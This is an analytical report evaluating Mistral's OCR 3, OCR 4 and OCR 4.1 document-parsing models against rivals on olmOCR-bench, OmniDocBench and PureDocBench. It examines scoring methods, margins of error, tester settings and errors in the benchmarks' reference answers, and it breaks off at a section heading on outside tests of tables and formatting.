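The DocVQA result and Mistral's statement, reported by The Decoder, that OCR 3 beat OCR 2 in 74% of cases and was particularly good at scanned forms could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If OCR 3 lost most of the text on a quarter of pages and was slightly better on the rest, it would win about three quarters of page comparisons but lose about a quarter of the answers that OCR 2 had captured. In DocVQA it lost about 27%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the example shows why a high win rate can't rule out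 serious failures.

CodeSOTA, which doesn't appear to sell an OCR system, tested OCR 3 on 19 December 2025, the day after its release. According to CodeSOTA's *Mistral OCR 3*, the site ran all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench through Mistral's API for $2.71, which matches OCR 3's list price. OCR 3 scored 70.88 for tables when the comparison included the text in the cells, and 75.3 for structure alone. Mistral's own figure for tables was far higher, at 96.6%, according to the programming tutorial site PyImageSearch.

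Both table figures could be right despite the 26-point difference, because the two tests used different documents and an "accuracy" of 96.6% may not mean the same thing as a tree-similarity score. Scores in CodeSOTA's test also varied widely by document type, from 88.0 for tables in exam papers to 58.3 for those in newspapers. Even the highest was well below 96.6, so Mistral's figure was a poor guide to the model's performance on these pages.

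CodeSOTA's numbers also need some care. Two days later, it gave OCR 3 4.4% for table parsing on another benchmark, OCRBench v2, and attributed the low score to the format that benchmark requires. On its own, that score would suggest that OCR 3 couldn't read tables at all. The 78% listed for OCR 3 in CodeSOTA's *olmOCR-Bench* is the site's estimate from Mistral's 74% win rate, which can't be converted into a pass rate. Wikiel (2026) explains in *Mistral OCR 3's verified OmniDocBench component results differ materially* that the site's "verified" label doesn't by itself mean that an independent team repeated a test.

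The overall OmniDocBench score of 79.75 seems to have a problem, too. CodeSOTA says it averaged the text, table and formula scores, using a formula measure called CDM, which compares how formulas look when printed. But the average comes to 79.75 only with a formula score of about 78.2, which is the result of comparing the LaTeX code character by character. Even a perfect formula score would have raised OCR 3's overall score to only 87.0.

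Mistral reports 93.07 for OCR 4 on OmniDocBench. If it used the same version of the benchmark and the same average as CodeSOTA, OCR 4 must have scored at least 79 on tables, which is at least 8 points higher than CodeSOTA measured for OCR 3. That would be a large gain in six months, but not an implausible one for a new model. Differences in how Mistral and CodeSOTA prepared the output could also explain part of it.

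The older results can't stand in for a test of OCR 4, because Mistral may have fixed whatever went wrong on DocVQA, or the new model may have the same fault. But they do give buyers reason to expect that Mistral's internal figures could again be a poor guide to performance on some public datasets, as they were with OCR 3. Buyers can't tell from the size of the earlier gaps how many points to subtract from OCR 4's scores. On tables, at least, the new model did well in a test by Pulse, which had no reason to favour it. Pulse scored OCR 4 at 86.2%, second only to its own product.

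## Whether OCR 4 ranked first on olmOCR-bench

Outsiders can check Mistral's claim to first place on olmOCR-bench more easily than its other claims about the model, because the benchmark's pages, tests and scoring program are all public. OCR 4 wasn't first according to the scores developers had published when it came out on 23 June 2026. At least three rival models had higher scores, and the leader was 2.4 points ahead. But a model's score can vary by four or five points depending on who runs the test, so Mistral may well have found OCR 4 in first place in an honest test of its own.

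### What the tests check

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, launched olmOCR-bench on 19 May 2025, according to *olmocr* (2025), the home page of Ai2's OCR software. Ai2 was converting PDFs into training text for its language models and wanted to know where the conversion went wrong. It collected 1,403 English-language pages that are hard for OCR systems. LlamaIndex's *OlmOCR Bench Review* lists some of the sources: research papers, out-of-copyright maths textbooks, the Library of Congress's digital archives and dense pages from the Internet Archive.

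A tester scores a system by giving it each page and running a few pass-or-fail tests on the text it returns. *The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026) describes six kinds of test. The table and formula examples below are based on its examples, and the others are invented.

| Kind of test | Example of a condition the output must meet |
|---|---|
| Text presence | It contains the phrase "tensile strength of the alloy". |
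| Text absence | It doesn't contain the page number, 214. |
| Reading order | The end of the left column comes before the start of the right column, with no caption in between. |
| Table | The value 0.4 is in the row for the model "moOCR", under the heading "Score". |
| Formula | A formula with a bar over the letter x looks the same as the original when displayed. |
| Robustness | It doesn't repeat the same phrase over and over or switch to another language's characters. |

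The table example shows why Ai2 chose tests like these over a count of wrong characters. One output set each heading in bold separately, while the reference set the whole row in bold. Its code differed a lot from the reference, but the displayed table looked identical, so it passed. A second output had nearly the same code as the reference but failed because it put 0.4 in the column for the model's size. A character comparison would have ranked the second output higher, with a difference of 3.70 from the reference, compared with 32.08 for the first.

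For formulas, the scoring program displays the model's output and the reference formula with KaTeX, software that shows LaTeX on web pages, and compares the positions of the symbols. An output can use a different command for a bar over an x and still pass. But in Ai2's example, an output failed because its x was upright instead of slanted, a difference many readers wouldn't notice.

The text-absence tests penalize systems that keep page numbers and running titles. This suits Ai2, which wants training text for language models without that clutter, but a law firm that cites documents by page would want the page numbers kept.

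### How eight categories make one score

Ai2 sorts the tests into seven categories by type of page. An eighth category, base, contains the robustness checks, which are not among the 7,010 tests. The table shows test counts from the benchmark's dataset card and results for two Mistral models. Ai2 tested the first Mistral OCR, from March 2025, and LightOn, another French AI company, tested OCR 4.1. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) reprints LightOn's scores. Rangapur and colleagues work at LlamaIndex, which sells a competing document parser, and LightOn also makes competing models.

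| Category | Tests | First Mistral OCR | OCR 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv maths (formulas in research papers) | 2,927 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| Old scans with maths | 458 | 67.5 | 72.3 |
| Tables | 1,020 | 60.6 | 85.9 |
| Old scans | 526 | 29.3 | 47.9 |
| Headers and footers | 753 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| Multi-column pages | 884 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
| Long tiny text | 442 | 77.1 | 91.2 |
| Base | – | 99.4 | 99.5 |
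| **Overall** | **7,010** | **72.0** | **81.9** |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the eight pass rates. For OCR 4.1, the rates in the last column add up to 655.3, so its score is 655.3 ÷ 8 = 81.9.

Each category therefore counts for an eighth of the overall score. If OCR 4.1 had passed 80.3% of the old scans with maths instead of 72.3%, its overall score would have risen by one point, to 82.9.

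olmOCR-bench gives its eight categories equal weight even though they contain different numbers of tests, so some tests count for much more than others. The arXiv maths category has 42% of the tests but only an eighth of the weight. An 8-point gain in any category raises the overall score by one point, which means passing 234 more tests in arXiv maths but only 35 more in long tiny text. The weighting makes little difference to OCR 4.1, which would score about 81.5 if all 7,010 tests counted equally. It could matter more for a model that is unusually good or bad at formulas.

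The Base category hardly separates the leading systems, since nearly all of them score above 99 on it. It mainly raises every system's overall score, and without it OCR 4.1 would average 79.4. The old scans category lowers overall scores. The best published score in that category among the nine systems that Rangapur and colleagues list is 58.2, so a system can score 85 overall and still fail half the tests on historical documents.

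Mistral's models have improved from 72.0 to 81.9 on olmOCR-bench. Scores on tables rose 25 points, which accounts for almost a third of the overall gain, and scores on old scans rose nearly 19. Different testers ran the older and newer models, so some of the change may come from their methods, but probably not a 25-point gain in tables.

### Which rivals had higher scores

Three developers had published higher scores than OCR 4's before its release:

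| Model | Overall score | Date | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 87.6 ± 0.8 | May 2026 | INF Team, its developer |
| Nanonets OCR-3 | 87.4 | By April 2026 | IDP Leaderboard |
| Chandra 2 | 85.9, later corrected to 85.8 | March 2026 | Datalab, its developer |
| Mistral OCR 4.0 | 85.20 | June 2026 | Mistral, its developer |

The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* confirms the 87.6 and gives 86.0 for a smaller model, Infinity-Parser2-Flash, released on the same day. The Nanonets score appears on the IDP Leaderboard, a ranking site that Nanonets launched, so it is no more independent than the others. But the site does give category results, which together with the overall score imply about 99.7 for the base category. That is in line with other leading systems, so Nanonets doesn't seem to have left out a weak category.

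In its highlights, Mistral claims first place without qualification, which is wrong if the claim covers all published scores, since OCR 4 was fourth in this list. Further down the post, Mistral claims first place only among the models it tested, and the published scores can't refute that. This narrower claim depends on whether Mistral ran the competing models properly, and Vik Paruchuri of Datalab disputes that it did so for Chandra 2.

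Other developers make similar claims. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* calls the model's score of 87.6 a new state of the art and names dots.mocr as the strongest rival, 3.7 points behind at 83.9. That comparison overstates the lead, because Datalab had already published 85.9 for Chandra 2, and Nanonets was only 0.2 points behind Infinity-Parser2.

### How much of a lead could be luck

The "± 0.8" after a score is a margin of error like the one for the 72% win rate, but it covers luck in the choice of tests, not documents. For an average of eight pass rates, where category i has a pass rate pᵢ and nᵢ tests, the 95% margin is approximately

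margin = 1.96 × √(sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) ÷ nᵢ) ÷ 8

OCR 4.1's results give a margin of error of about 1.0 point. This fits the published margins for other systems, which are mostly between 0.8 and 1.1. About 60% of the uncertainty comes from the two categories of old scans, because they contain few tests (a seventh of the total) and the systems often fail them.

olmOCR-bench has about five tests per page, and tests on the same page aren't independent. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the margin of error would grow from 1.0 to about 1.3 points.

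OCR 4 scored 0.6 points below Chandra 2's corrected score. If the two scores had margins of error of 1.0 and 0.8 points and their errors were unrelated, the margin for the difference would be about 1.3 points. The actual margin is probably somewhat smaller, because both systems were tested on the same pages and tend to fail on the same ones. Still, a gap of 0.6 points is too small to show which model is more accurate. Infinity-Parser2-Pro's lead of 2.4 points is too large to be explained by the choice of tests.

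Mistral's text gives no margin of error for the 85.20 score, and the second decimal place suggests more precision than the benchmark has. A single test in the "long tiny text" category changes the overall score by almost 0.03 points.

### Why honest testers get different scores

The margins don't cover differences in how people run the test. Ai2 distributes the pages as PDFs, but most vision-language models need images, so testers have to choose an image size. They also have to choose a prompt and clean-up rules.

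Rangapur and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They ran seven models, including their own OCRia-1, with each page 1,288 pixels on its longer side, and applied the same clean-up rules to all the outputs. Six of the models had published scores from their developers:

| Model | Published score | LlamaIndex's run at 1,288 pixels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 87.6 | 83.2 | −4.4 |
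| LightOnOCR-3 | 86.3 | 82.1 | −4.2 |
| Chandra 2 | 85.8 | 81.2 | −4.6 |
| dots.mocr | 83.9 | 80.1 | −3.8 |
| Surya OCR 2 | 83.3 | 77.6 | −5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-2 | 75.2 | 73.4 | −1.8 |

All six scored lower than in the published figures. Chandra 2 lost the most on long tiny text, dropping from 93.7 to 81.2. It lost 6.6 points on arXiv maths and about 5 on tables, but almost nothing on headers and footers. One would expect this pattern from a smaller image, because small print and formula subscripts become hard to read first.

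A vision-language model divides an image into squares and converts each into a token, the unit of data it works with. In the model family that OCRia-1 is built on, a token covers 32 by 32 pixels. At 150 dots per inch, that square holds three or four characters of 10-point text, or about twenty characters of 4-point text. A letter-size page that is 1,288 pixels on its long side has only about 117 dots per inch, so each token covers more text.

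Rangapur and colleagues also tested a single model with different image sizes, without retraining it. It scored 83.5 with about 1,240 tokens per page, from a 1,288-pixel image, and 85.9 with 2,451 tokens, from a 1,822-pixel image. That 2.4-point gain is as large as Infinity-Parser2-Pro's lead over OCR 4. When they shrank the page to 266 tokens, the score dropped to 45.7. Even enlarging the 1,288-pixel image, which adds no detail, raised the score by 0.9 points, apparently because the model had more tokens for each letter.

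Image size explains only part of Chandra 2's drop. Rangapur and colleagues found that rendering the pages at 212 dots per inch improved its score by 2 points, less than half of the 4.6-point gap. The rest must come from other differences between the two runs, perhaps the prompt or the clean-up. The report also gives two scores for OCRia-1, 84.6 and 83.5, and describes both as runs at 1,288 pixels.

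LlamaIndex calls 1,288 pixels the benchmark's standard image size. It began as a setting for Ai2's own model. In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) tried several sizes and chose 1,288 as a reasonable balance between score and speed, noting that larger images tend to help many models a little. Using 1,288 pixels for every model treats them all alike but may hold back those designed for larger images. Letting each developer choose the size shows each model's best performance but may require more computing. Both approaches are defensible, and they can rank the same models differently.

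Image size could explain the dispute between Mistral and Datalab without either having misreported its results. If Mistral tested competing models on 1,288-pixel images, as LlamaIndex did, it could have measured about 81 for Chandra 2 while Datalab's own code produced almost 86. OCR 4's score of 85.20 would rank first against LlamaIndex's figures. Mistral's release post doesn't state the image size, so this explanation is a guess.

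Prompts can matter about as much. Ai2 found that it had been running the first version of its own model with the image and the written instruction in a different order than in training. Fixing the order raised the model's score from 72.8 to 75.8. Ai2 built both the model and the benchmark and still made this mistake, so a company that runs a dozen competitors' models could easily make a similar one.

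Ai2 has also published very different scores for the same models at different times. In 2025 it scored Qwen 2 VL, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, at 31.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2 at 57.8. The 2026 paper by Poznanski and colleagues gives them 61.3 and 66.3. Ai2 probably found a better way to run the two models. Changes to the benchmark are unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-4o's score rose by only 0.8 points.

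Testers don't always include the same categories, either. LightOn reported 83.2 for LightOnOCR-2 but excluded the header and footer tests. The model passed only 19.7% of them, and including them lowers its overall score to 75.2. Excluding them is reasonable for a customer who wants everything on the page, but the 83.2 shouldn't be ranked against scores that cover all eight categories.

### From 85.20 to 81.9

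Mistral's 85.20 for OCR 4.0 and LightOn's 81.9 for OCR 4.1 are 3.3 points apart. Both companies used the same benchmark, so the difference has to come from the model, the way each company ran it, or random variation between runs. The margin of about one point doesn't help explain the difference, because it describes how scores would vary with other tests.

OCR 4.1 could be less accurate than 4.0, but there is no other evidence of this. Mistral lists no change to the text recognition, and companies rarely replace a model within a month with a less accurate one. Different settings seem a more likely explanation.

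LightOn's average is 3.3 points lower than Mistral's, so its category scores add up to 26 points less. No single category obviously explains the gap. Mistral removed headers and footers before scoring, but LightOn's run already passed 91.4% of the header and footer tests, and a perfect result there would have raised its average by only 1.1 points.

Formulas are a more likely explanation for the gap. OCR 4.1 has the lowest score of the nine systems on arXiv maths, and on old scans with maths it is 9 points behind the next lowest. The tester may have caused some of this by not converting its formulas to the notation the scoring program expects. But to close the whole gap, OCR 4.1 would have to average 90.6 in the two maths categories, and none of the other eight systems has a published average that high, so formulas could explain only part of the gap.

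The table format may also have contributed. Some table tests depend on which columns a header spans, and according to the dataset card, a system that writes only Markdown tables can't get full marks. If Mistral used HTML and LightOn used Markdown, Mistral would have had an advantage of perhaps one point overall.

Each company also has an interest in the score it published. Mistral was advertising OCR 4, and LightOn published its score for OCR 4.1 in an October post introducing its own model, LightOnOCR-3, for which it reported 86.3. The scores could differ without either company cheating, since developers usually know best how to set up their own models. If so, Mistral's 85.20 is probably close to the best OCR 4 can do on this benchmark, and LightOn's 81.9 is closer to what a customer might get without much adjustment.

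A company that sells no OCR system would be best placed to settle whether OCR 4 ranked first, and Ai2 comes close because it gives its own OCR model away. Its 2025 ranking put a competitor, the first Chandra, ahead of that model by 83.1 to 82.4. The Mistral entry in that ranking is still the first version, from March 2025, so the ranking does not cover OCR 4.

### The highest scores in late 2026

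Infinity-Parser2-Pro still has the highest of these published scores, at 87.6, followed by Nanonets OCR-3 (87.4), LightOnOCR-3 (86.3), Infinity-Parser2-Flash (86.0) and Chandra 2 (85.8). OCR 4 would be sixth with Mistral's own figure of 85.20.

OCR 4.1 scores 81.9 in both of LlamaIndex's comparisons, but its rank differs. It is eighth of nine systems when the other developers' published scores are used, and fifth, ahead of Chandra 2, when LlamaIndex's runs at 1,288 pixels replace them. Rangapur and colleagues didn't rerun OCR 4.1 on this benchmark and give no image size for LightOn's run. The second comparison may therefore overstate OCR 4.1's rank, because its competitors were run on small images and it may have been run on larger ones.

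LlamaIndex's own model comes first in the second comparison, with 83.5 to Infinity-Parser2-Pro's 83.2, a difference well within the margin of error. The report's main results use only the three categories for tables and formulas, the elements LlamaIndex says OCRia-1 was built for. OCRia-1 leads there with 90.5, and OCR 4.1 has 80.3. The selection leaves out headers and footers, where OCRia-1 scored 81.4 and most of its rivals scored about 90 or more. Across all eight categories, OCRia-1's published score of 84.6 is below those of Infinity-Parser2-Pro, LightOnOCR-3 and Chandra 2.

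Scores have also risen because developers now train their models on the same kind of test. For olmOCR 2, Ai2 made artificial training pages, had the model transcribe each one 28 times, ran pass-or-fail tests on the results and used the pass rates as rewards. Poznanski and colleagues put the gain from this stage at 5.3 points, mostly on formulas and tables. LightOn has also used such tests as rewards, and LlamaIndex included a benchmark pass rate among the rewards for OCRia-1.

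A model trained in this way learns to read better, but also learns what the tests reward, such as leaving out page numbers and writing formulas in a form that KaTeX accepts. Part of its advantage may therefore disappear on a company's own documents. Mistral's release post doesn't describe how OCR 4 was trained. If Mistral didn't use such rewards, the benchmark may understate how well OCR 4 reads compared with rivals trained with them.

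The category scores are more useful than the overall ranking for choosing a system. OCR 4.1 scored about the same as Infinity-Parser2-Pro on multi-column pages (84.5 to 83.7), but 19 points lower on old scans with maths (72.3 to 91.3). Infinity-Parser2-Pro is therefore the better model to try first for digitising old maths textbooks.

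## Whether benchmark errors hide OCR 4's true accuracy

OCR 4 fell 14.8 points short of a perfect score on olmOCR-bench and 6.9 points short on OmniDocBench. Mistral says it audited the mismatches behind its scores and found that most were faults in the benchmarks, not errors by the model. If so, OCR 4's true accuracy is higher than its scores. That doesn't make it better than its rivals, because benchmark errors lower their scores too.

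The benchmarks contain errors. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduced a newer test called PureDocBench, reports 2,580 confirmed errors in OmniDocBench, but correcting them barely changed the scores of four systems. Two of Mistral's five complaints also have little or no bearing on its OmniDocBench score. The complaint with the best outside support is about equations that a system splits into pieces.

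### Mistral's five kinds of mismatch

| Kind of mismatch | Example | Why a correct reading fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | The page cites "Kowalski", but the reference has "Kowalksi". | The correct spelling differs from the reference. |
| Equivalent LaTeX | The model writes "x^2" and the reference has "x^{2}". | Both print as x², but the code is different. |
| Split equation | The reference has "a = b + c" as one equation. The model returns "a =" and "b + c". | The scoring program can't match the pieces to the whole. |
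| Word broken across columns | "certifi-" ends one column and "cates" starts the next. | The program records a reading-order failure. |
| Title confused with a header | A report's title is also the running header on its pages. | A test requires the header to be absent, but the title belongs in the text. |

The broken word is Mistral's example, and the other details are invented. Mistral also found references with missing or extra text, and some that transcribed blacked-out passages.

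Mistral doesn't say how many of these mismatches it checked, how many were of each kind or which benchmark they came from, so "most" could mean 51% or 95%. If benchmark faults caused just over half of the 14.8 points OCR 4 lost on olmOCR-bench, its score without those faults would be about 93.

Mistral also says the faults more often penalize correct output than reward incorrect output. An audit of mismatches can't show this, because it leaves out wrong answers that the benchmark accepted. Mistral would also have had to check the answers that passed, and it doesn't mention doing so. Undetected errors are probably common, since olmOCR-bench checks only a few details on each page.

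### How OmniDocBench scores a page

*OmniDocBench*, by Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, describes the original benchmark of 981 pages. The pages cover nine types of document, including academic papers, financial reports, handwritten notes and newspapers. Version 1.5 has 1,355 pages, in Chinese and English.

The scoring program first separates the tables and standalone formulas in a system's output from the rest, which it treats as text. It then pairs each piece with the matching piece of the reference. If a system has split a paragraph in two, the program joins the neighbouring pieces for as long as this improves the match. It uses a different measure for each kind of content:

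- For text, it uses normalized edit distance, which is similar to character error rate. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result.
- For tables, it uses tree edit distance similarity, including the text in the cells.
- For standalone formulas, it uses Character Detection Matching (CDM). The program typesets both formulas, finds the characters in the two images and checks how well they match.
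- For reading order, it uses the edit distance between the order of the text blocks in the output and in the reference.

In version 1.5, the overall score is an average of three of these:

overall = ((1 − text edit distance) × 100 + table similarity + formula score) ÷ 3

*MinerU2.5-Pro* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 96.37 for text, 93.42 for tables and 97.29 for formulas, which give its model an overall score of 95.69. Reading order has its own score and doesn't count towards the total.

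### Where a score of 93.07 ranks

Mistral doesn't say which version of OmniDocBench OCR 4 scored 93.07 on. It was probably version 1.5 or 1.6, because the original version's overall result was an edit distance, where lower is better. Wang and colleagues introduced version 1.6 in April 2026 with a new matching method and a set of harder pages.

| System | Overall score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 95.69 | 1.6 |
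| GLM-OCR | 94.62 | 1.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 94.50 | 1.5 |
| Qianfan-OCR | 93.12 | 1.5 |
| **Mistral OCR 4.0** | **93.07** | **Not stated** |
| MinerU2.5 | 92.98 | 1.6 |
| FireRed-OCR | 92.94 | 1.5 |

The version 1.5 scores come from CodeSOTA's *OmniDocBench*, a list last updated on 21 May 2026 that takes most of its scores from the developers' own papers. OCR 4 would be fourth on that list. On version 1.6, seven of the 18 systems that Wang and colleagues compared scored above OCR 4's 93.07, so it would be eighth. Mistral had good reason to leave OmniDocBench out of its claim to first place, since OCR 4 would not be first on either version.

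OCR 4 would rank first on Nanonets' list for *OmniDocBench* version 1.5, where Google's Gemini 3 Flash has the top score of 90.1. Nanonets, which sells a competing parser, ranks its own OCR-3 second with 90.0.

OCR 4 seems to be a large improvement on OCR 3. *Full-page Document Parsing on OmniDocBench*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists OCR 3 at 85.2 in March 2026, almost 8 points below OCR 4. (Coincidentally, OCR 4 scores 85.2 on a different benchmark, olmOCR-bench.) Different versions or settings may explain part of the gap.

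### Which complaints apply to which benchmark

Both benchmarks normally compare standalone formulas as displayed, so they should accept "x^2" for "x^{2}", although Mistral says string comparison causes equivalent LaTeX to be rejected.

String comparison would be a serious fault if the benchmarks used it, because it can change the order of systems as well as their scores. Ouyang and colleagues scored seven systems on formulas by both CDM and edit distance, a form of string comparison. GPT-4o was slightly ahead of UniMERNet, a specialized formula reader, by CDM (86.8 to 85.0), but its LaTeX was further from the reference code (an edit distance of 0.282 to 0.238).

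OCR 3 shows a similar difference. Wizwand lists a formula score of 84.3 using CDM, which accepts equivalent LaTeX, while CodeSOTA's test implies about 78. That gap changes the overall score by 2 points, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. With a formula score of 78, even perfect text and tables would give only 92.7 overall. Mistral's 93.07 is higher, so Mistral probably used CDM.

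Differences in notation can still lower a score by a few points in some cases. OmniDocBench converts formulas within a sentence to ordinary characters and compares them as part of the text, so an unusual LaTeX command could cause a mismatch. CDM also gives no credit for LaTeX that it can't typeset. But these problems are narrower than the one Mistral describes.

OmniDocBench's scoring program ignores headers and footers, so the complaint about titles and headers can't explain any of the points lost on that benchmark. The complaint does apply to olmOCR-bench, but in LightOn's run all of OCR 4.1's header and footer failures together lowered its score by only 1.1 points, and some of them were presumably real mistakes.

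Column order doesn't directly affect the overall score of 93.07 either, because that score doesn't include reading order. A stray hyphen in "certifi-cates" adds one character to the text edit distance, but on olmOCR-bench it could make a whole test fail if the scoring program looks for the unbroken word.

If a system returns a standalone equation as several fragments within a sentence, OmniDocBench's scoring program treats them as text and may find no formula to compare with the reference. The system could then get zero for an equation it read perfectly. Wang and colleagues, who include several of OmniDocBench's creators, acknowledge that version 1.5's matching systematically favours some output formats, and they designed version 1.6 to correct this. They have a stake in the result because their own model ranks first under the new rules.

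Splitting formulas could lower OCR 4's score enough to change its rank. Version 1.5 has 1,050 standalone formulas that count towards the score. If OCR 4 read 2% of them correctly but lost credit because it split them, its formula score would be about 2 points too low and its overall score about 0.7 points too low. Without that loss, it would pass Qianfan-OCR. It would match GLM-OCR only if it had lost credit for about 49 correctly read formulas this way and GLM-OCR had lost none. If Mistral used version 1.6, the new matching should already have removed much of the problem.

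### Errors that change the order of systems

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tests, and the reference is wrong in 50 of them. Model A passes 900 of the other 950 and model B passes 880. If both fail the 50 faulty tests, they score 90% and 88%. Correcting the references would raise their scores to about 94.7% and 92.6%, assuming each model passes those 50 tests at the same rate as the rest. In this example, the errors lower both models' scores but don't change their ranking.

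Now suppose the references are right, but 50 tests reject a way of writing formulas that only A uses. Out of 1,000 items, A reads 930 correctly and B reads 900. The 50 rejections lower A's score to 88%, below B's 90%, even though A read more items correctly. Only a fault of this second kind, which affects some systems more than others, could mean that a lower-scoring system is actually the most accurate.

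Mistral's audit can't separate the two kinds, because Mistral reports checking only the mismatches behind its own scores. To show that benchmark faults lowered OCR 4's rank, Mistral would have to check its rivals' failures by the same rules. On olmOCR-bench, Infinity-Parser2-Pro's published score is 2.4 points higher than OCR 4's, so unfair tests could explain the gap only if they lowered OCR 4's score by at least 2.4 points more than Infinity-Parser2-Pro's.

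The rivals' scores also limit how many tests can be impossible to pass. Mistral says the faults are concentrated in mathematical, scientific and multi-column documents. Infinity-Parser2-Pro passed 91.3% of the tests on old scans with maths, so at most 8.7% of them can be impossible. OCR 4.1 failed 27.7% of the same tests in LightOn's run. It therefore failed at least 19% of the tests in that category where a rival passed, either because it misread the page or because it wrote the answer in a form that the scoring program rejected.

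LightOn's results also show that Mistral's explanation could be right for most mismatches but still not account for most of the lost points. OCR 4.1 failed nearly 1,300 tests, about 60% of them in the two maths categories and the multi-column category. But these three categories account for only 7.6 of the 18.1 points it lost, or 42%, because the benchmark weights all categories equally. It lost another 6.5 points on old scans without maths. Some references for those scans may be wrong too, but Mistral doesn't list old scans among the documents where the faults are concentrated.

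### An outside audit of OmniDocBench

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* provides the best independent evidence on wrong reference answers. The researchers ran two models, MinerU2.5-Pro and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, on the 21,353 content blocks that count towards scores in OmniDocBench 1.5. If both models agreed with the reference answer, the researchers generally accepted it. Otherwise, people checked the page with help from one of Anthropic's Claude models.

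The researchers confirmed errors in 2,580 blocks, or 12.1%, spread over almost a third of the pages. Nearly three quarters were wrong characters, such as "Submlsslon" for "Submission". In one table, the reference had "-0.154" where the page had "-15.4%", so a system that copied the page correctly lost points. The true number of errors is probably higher, because nobody checked 8,685 blocks where both models matched the reference, and the models and the reference could share a mistake. The latest release of the benchmark the researchers examined still had 98% of the errors.

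So Mistral is right that wrong references are common. But when the researchers corrected them and rescored four systems, little changed:

| System | Text edit distance, before → after | Table similarity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 0.037 → 0.036 | 90.8 → 91.1 |
| Logics-Parsing-v2 | 0.042 → 0.041 | 85.2 → 85.4 |
| MinerU2.5 | 0.045 → 0.044 | 84.1 → 84.3 |
| FireRed-OCR | 0.102 → 0.102 | 77.4 → 77.6 |

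The order stayed the same on both measures. Together, the changes in text and tables would raise each overall score by less than 0.2 points. Most of the errors involve only a character or two, which hardly affects the edit distance for a whole paragraph. A shift of that size could reverse the order of OCR 4 and Qianfan-OCR, which are 0.05 points apart, but not close the roughly 1.6-point gap to GLM-OCR.

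The researchers go further and call OmniDocBench's rankings unreliable, partly because the leading models are only 1 to 2 points apart while 9.4% of all blocks contain errors. That comparison is misleading because a block counts as wrong even if only one letter is wrong, which makes the error rate a poor guide to how far correcting the errors would move scores. The researchers' rescoring is better evidence, though it covers just four systems, most of them with scores far apart, and gives no formula results.

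Some reference errors could still favour particular systems. Ouyang and colleagues drafted the text references with PaddleOCR and the table references with GPT-4o, then had people correct them. If a PaddleOCR mistake survived the checks, a newer PaddleOCR model that made the same mistake would be marked correct, while OCR 4 would be marked wrong for reading the page correctly. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 is ahead of OCR 4, but it wasn't among the four systems that the researchers rescored, and there is no evidence that it benefited from such errors.

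How a tester runs a system can affect its score much more than errors in the references do. FireRed-OCR's developers report an overall score of 92.94, but its text and table results in the rescoring would allow at most 89.1, even with perfect formulas. If the rescoring covered the whole benchmark, the two runs differ by at least 3.8 points, many times the effect of correcting the references.

### New pages with traceable sources

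OmniDocBench may also make systems look better than they are. Its pages have been public since late 2024, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Its highest scores are close together, and LlamaIndex, another seller of parsing software, has argued that the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems well. Developers often claim to lead it. For example, *Youtu-Parsing* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese technology company Tencent, claims the best results on both OmniDocBench and olmOCR-bench.

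PureDocBench, released in May 2026, generates new pages instead of reusing old ones. Its creators wrote instructions for 66 types of document, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Language models turned these instructions into web pages with text, tables and formulas, and people rejected the badly laid-out ones. A browser converted each remaining page to an image. The reference comes from the same web code as the image, so anyone can trace a disputed character back to its source.

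Each of the 1,475 pages has three versions. The first is clean, and the second has digital damage such as fax noise, bleeding ink or heavy compression. For the third, the researchers photographed printed pages, photocopies and screens, or took screenshots and compressed them as social media sites do. All three have the same reference, so a lower score on a damaged page must come from the image.

Specialized models that analyse the layout before reading each region lost an average of 4.9 points on digitally damaged pages and 14.2 on the photographed and compressed ones. General-purpose models lost 1.0 and 8.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 18th on clean pages but first on the photographed and compressed ones, where its score rose from 70.0 to 72.0. The researchers suggest that general-purpose models cope better because their training data includes more poor-quality images.

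Mistral's models are absent from both the 40 systems in the first version of the study and the 58 in a later version. But the four systems closest to OCR 4 on the version 1.5 list are included:

| System | OmniDocBench 1.5 | PureDocBench, clean | Digital damage | Photographed or compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR | 94.62 | 68.65 | 63.06 | 58.31 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 94.50 | 73.01 | 66.73 | 60.50 |
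| Qianfan-OCR | 93.12 | 57.22 | 50.85 | 45.06 |
| FireRed-OCR | 92.94 | 70.81 | 68.49 | 57.42 |

These systems are within 1.7 points of each other on OmniDocBench but almost 16 points apart on PureDocBench's clean pages, where they also rank in a different order. OCR 4's score of 93.07 is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on new pages. It might do as well as PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 or as badly as Qianfan-OCR.

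PureDocBench also has weaknesses. It avoids most wrong reference answers, but it may still penalize split equations because it uses OmniDocBench's scoring method. Its pages are also much denser than OmniDocBench's, with about twice as much text on a typical page and tables on 79% of pages, compared with 26%.

Image size may explain much of the low scores. Before running the models on its own server, the team shrank every page to about 1,024 pixels on its longer side, which removed more than 90% of a typical page's pixels. Smaller images also lowered scores in LlamaIndex's runs of olmOCR-bench, so the systems in the table might do considerably better on full-size pages, and their order could change again.

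Newer models have already raised the best clean-page score from 78.4 in the first version of the study to 87.2 in the later one. TeleOCR, the specialized model that scored 87.2, scored 69.1 on the photographed and compressed pages, behind general-purpose models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash (75.7) and Claude Opus 5 (75.3).

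## How OCR 4 and 4.1 did on tables, charts and formatting in outside tests

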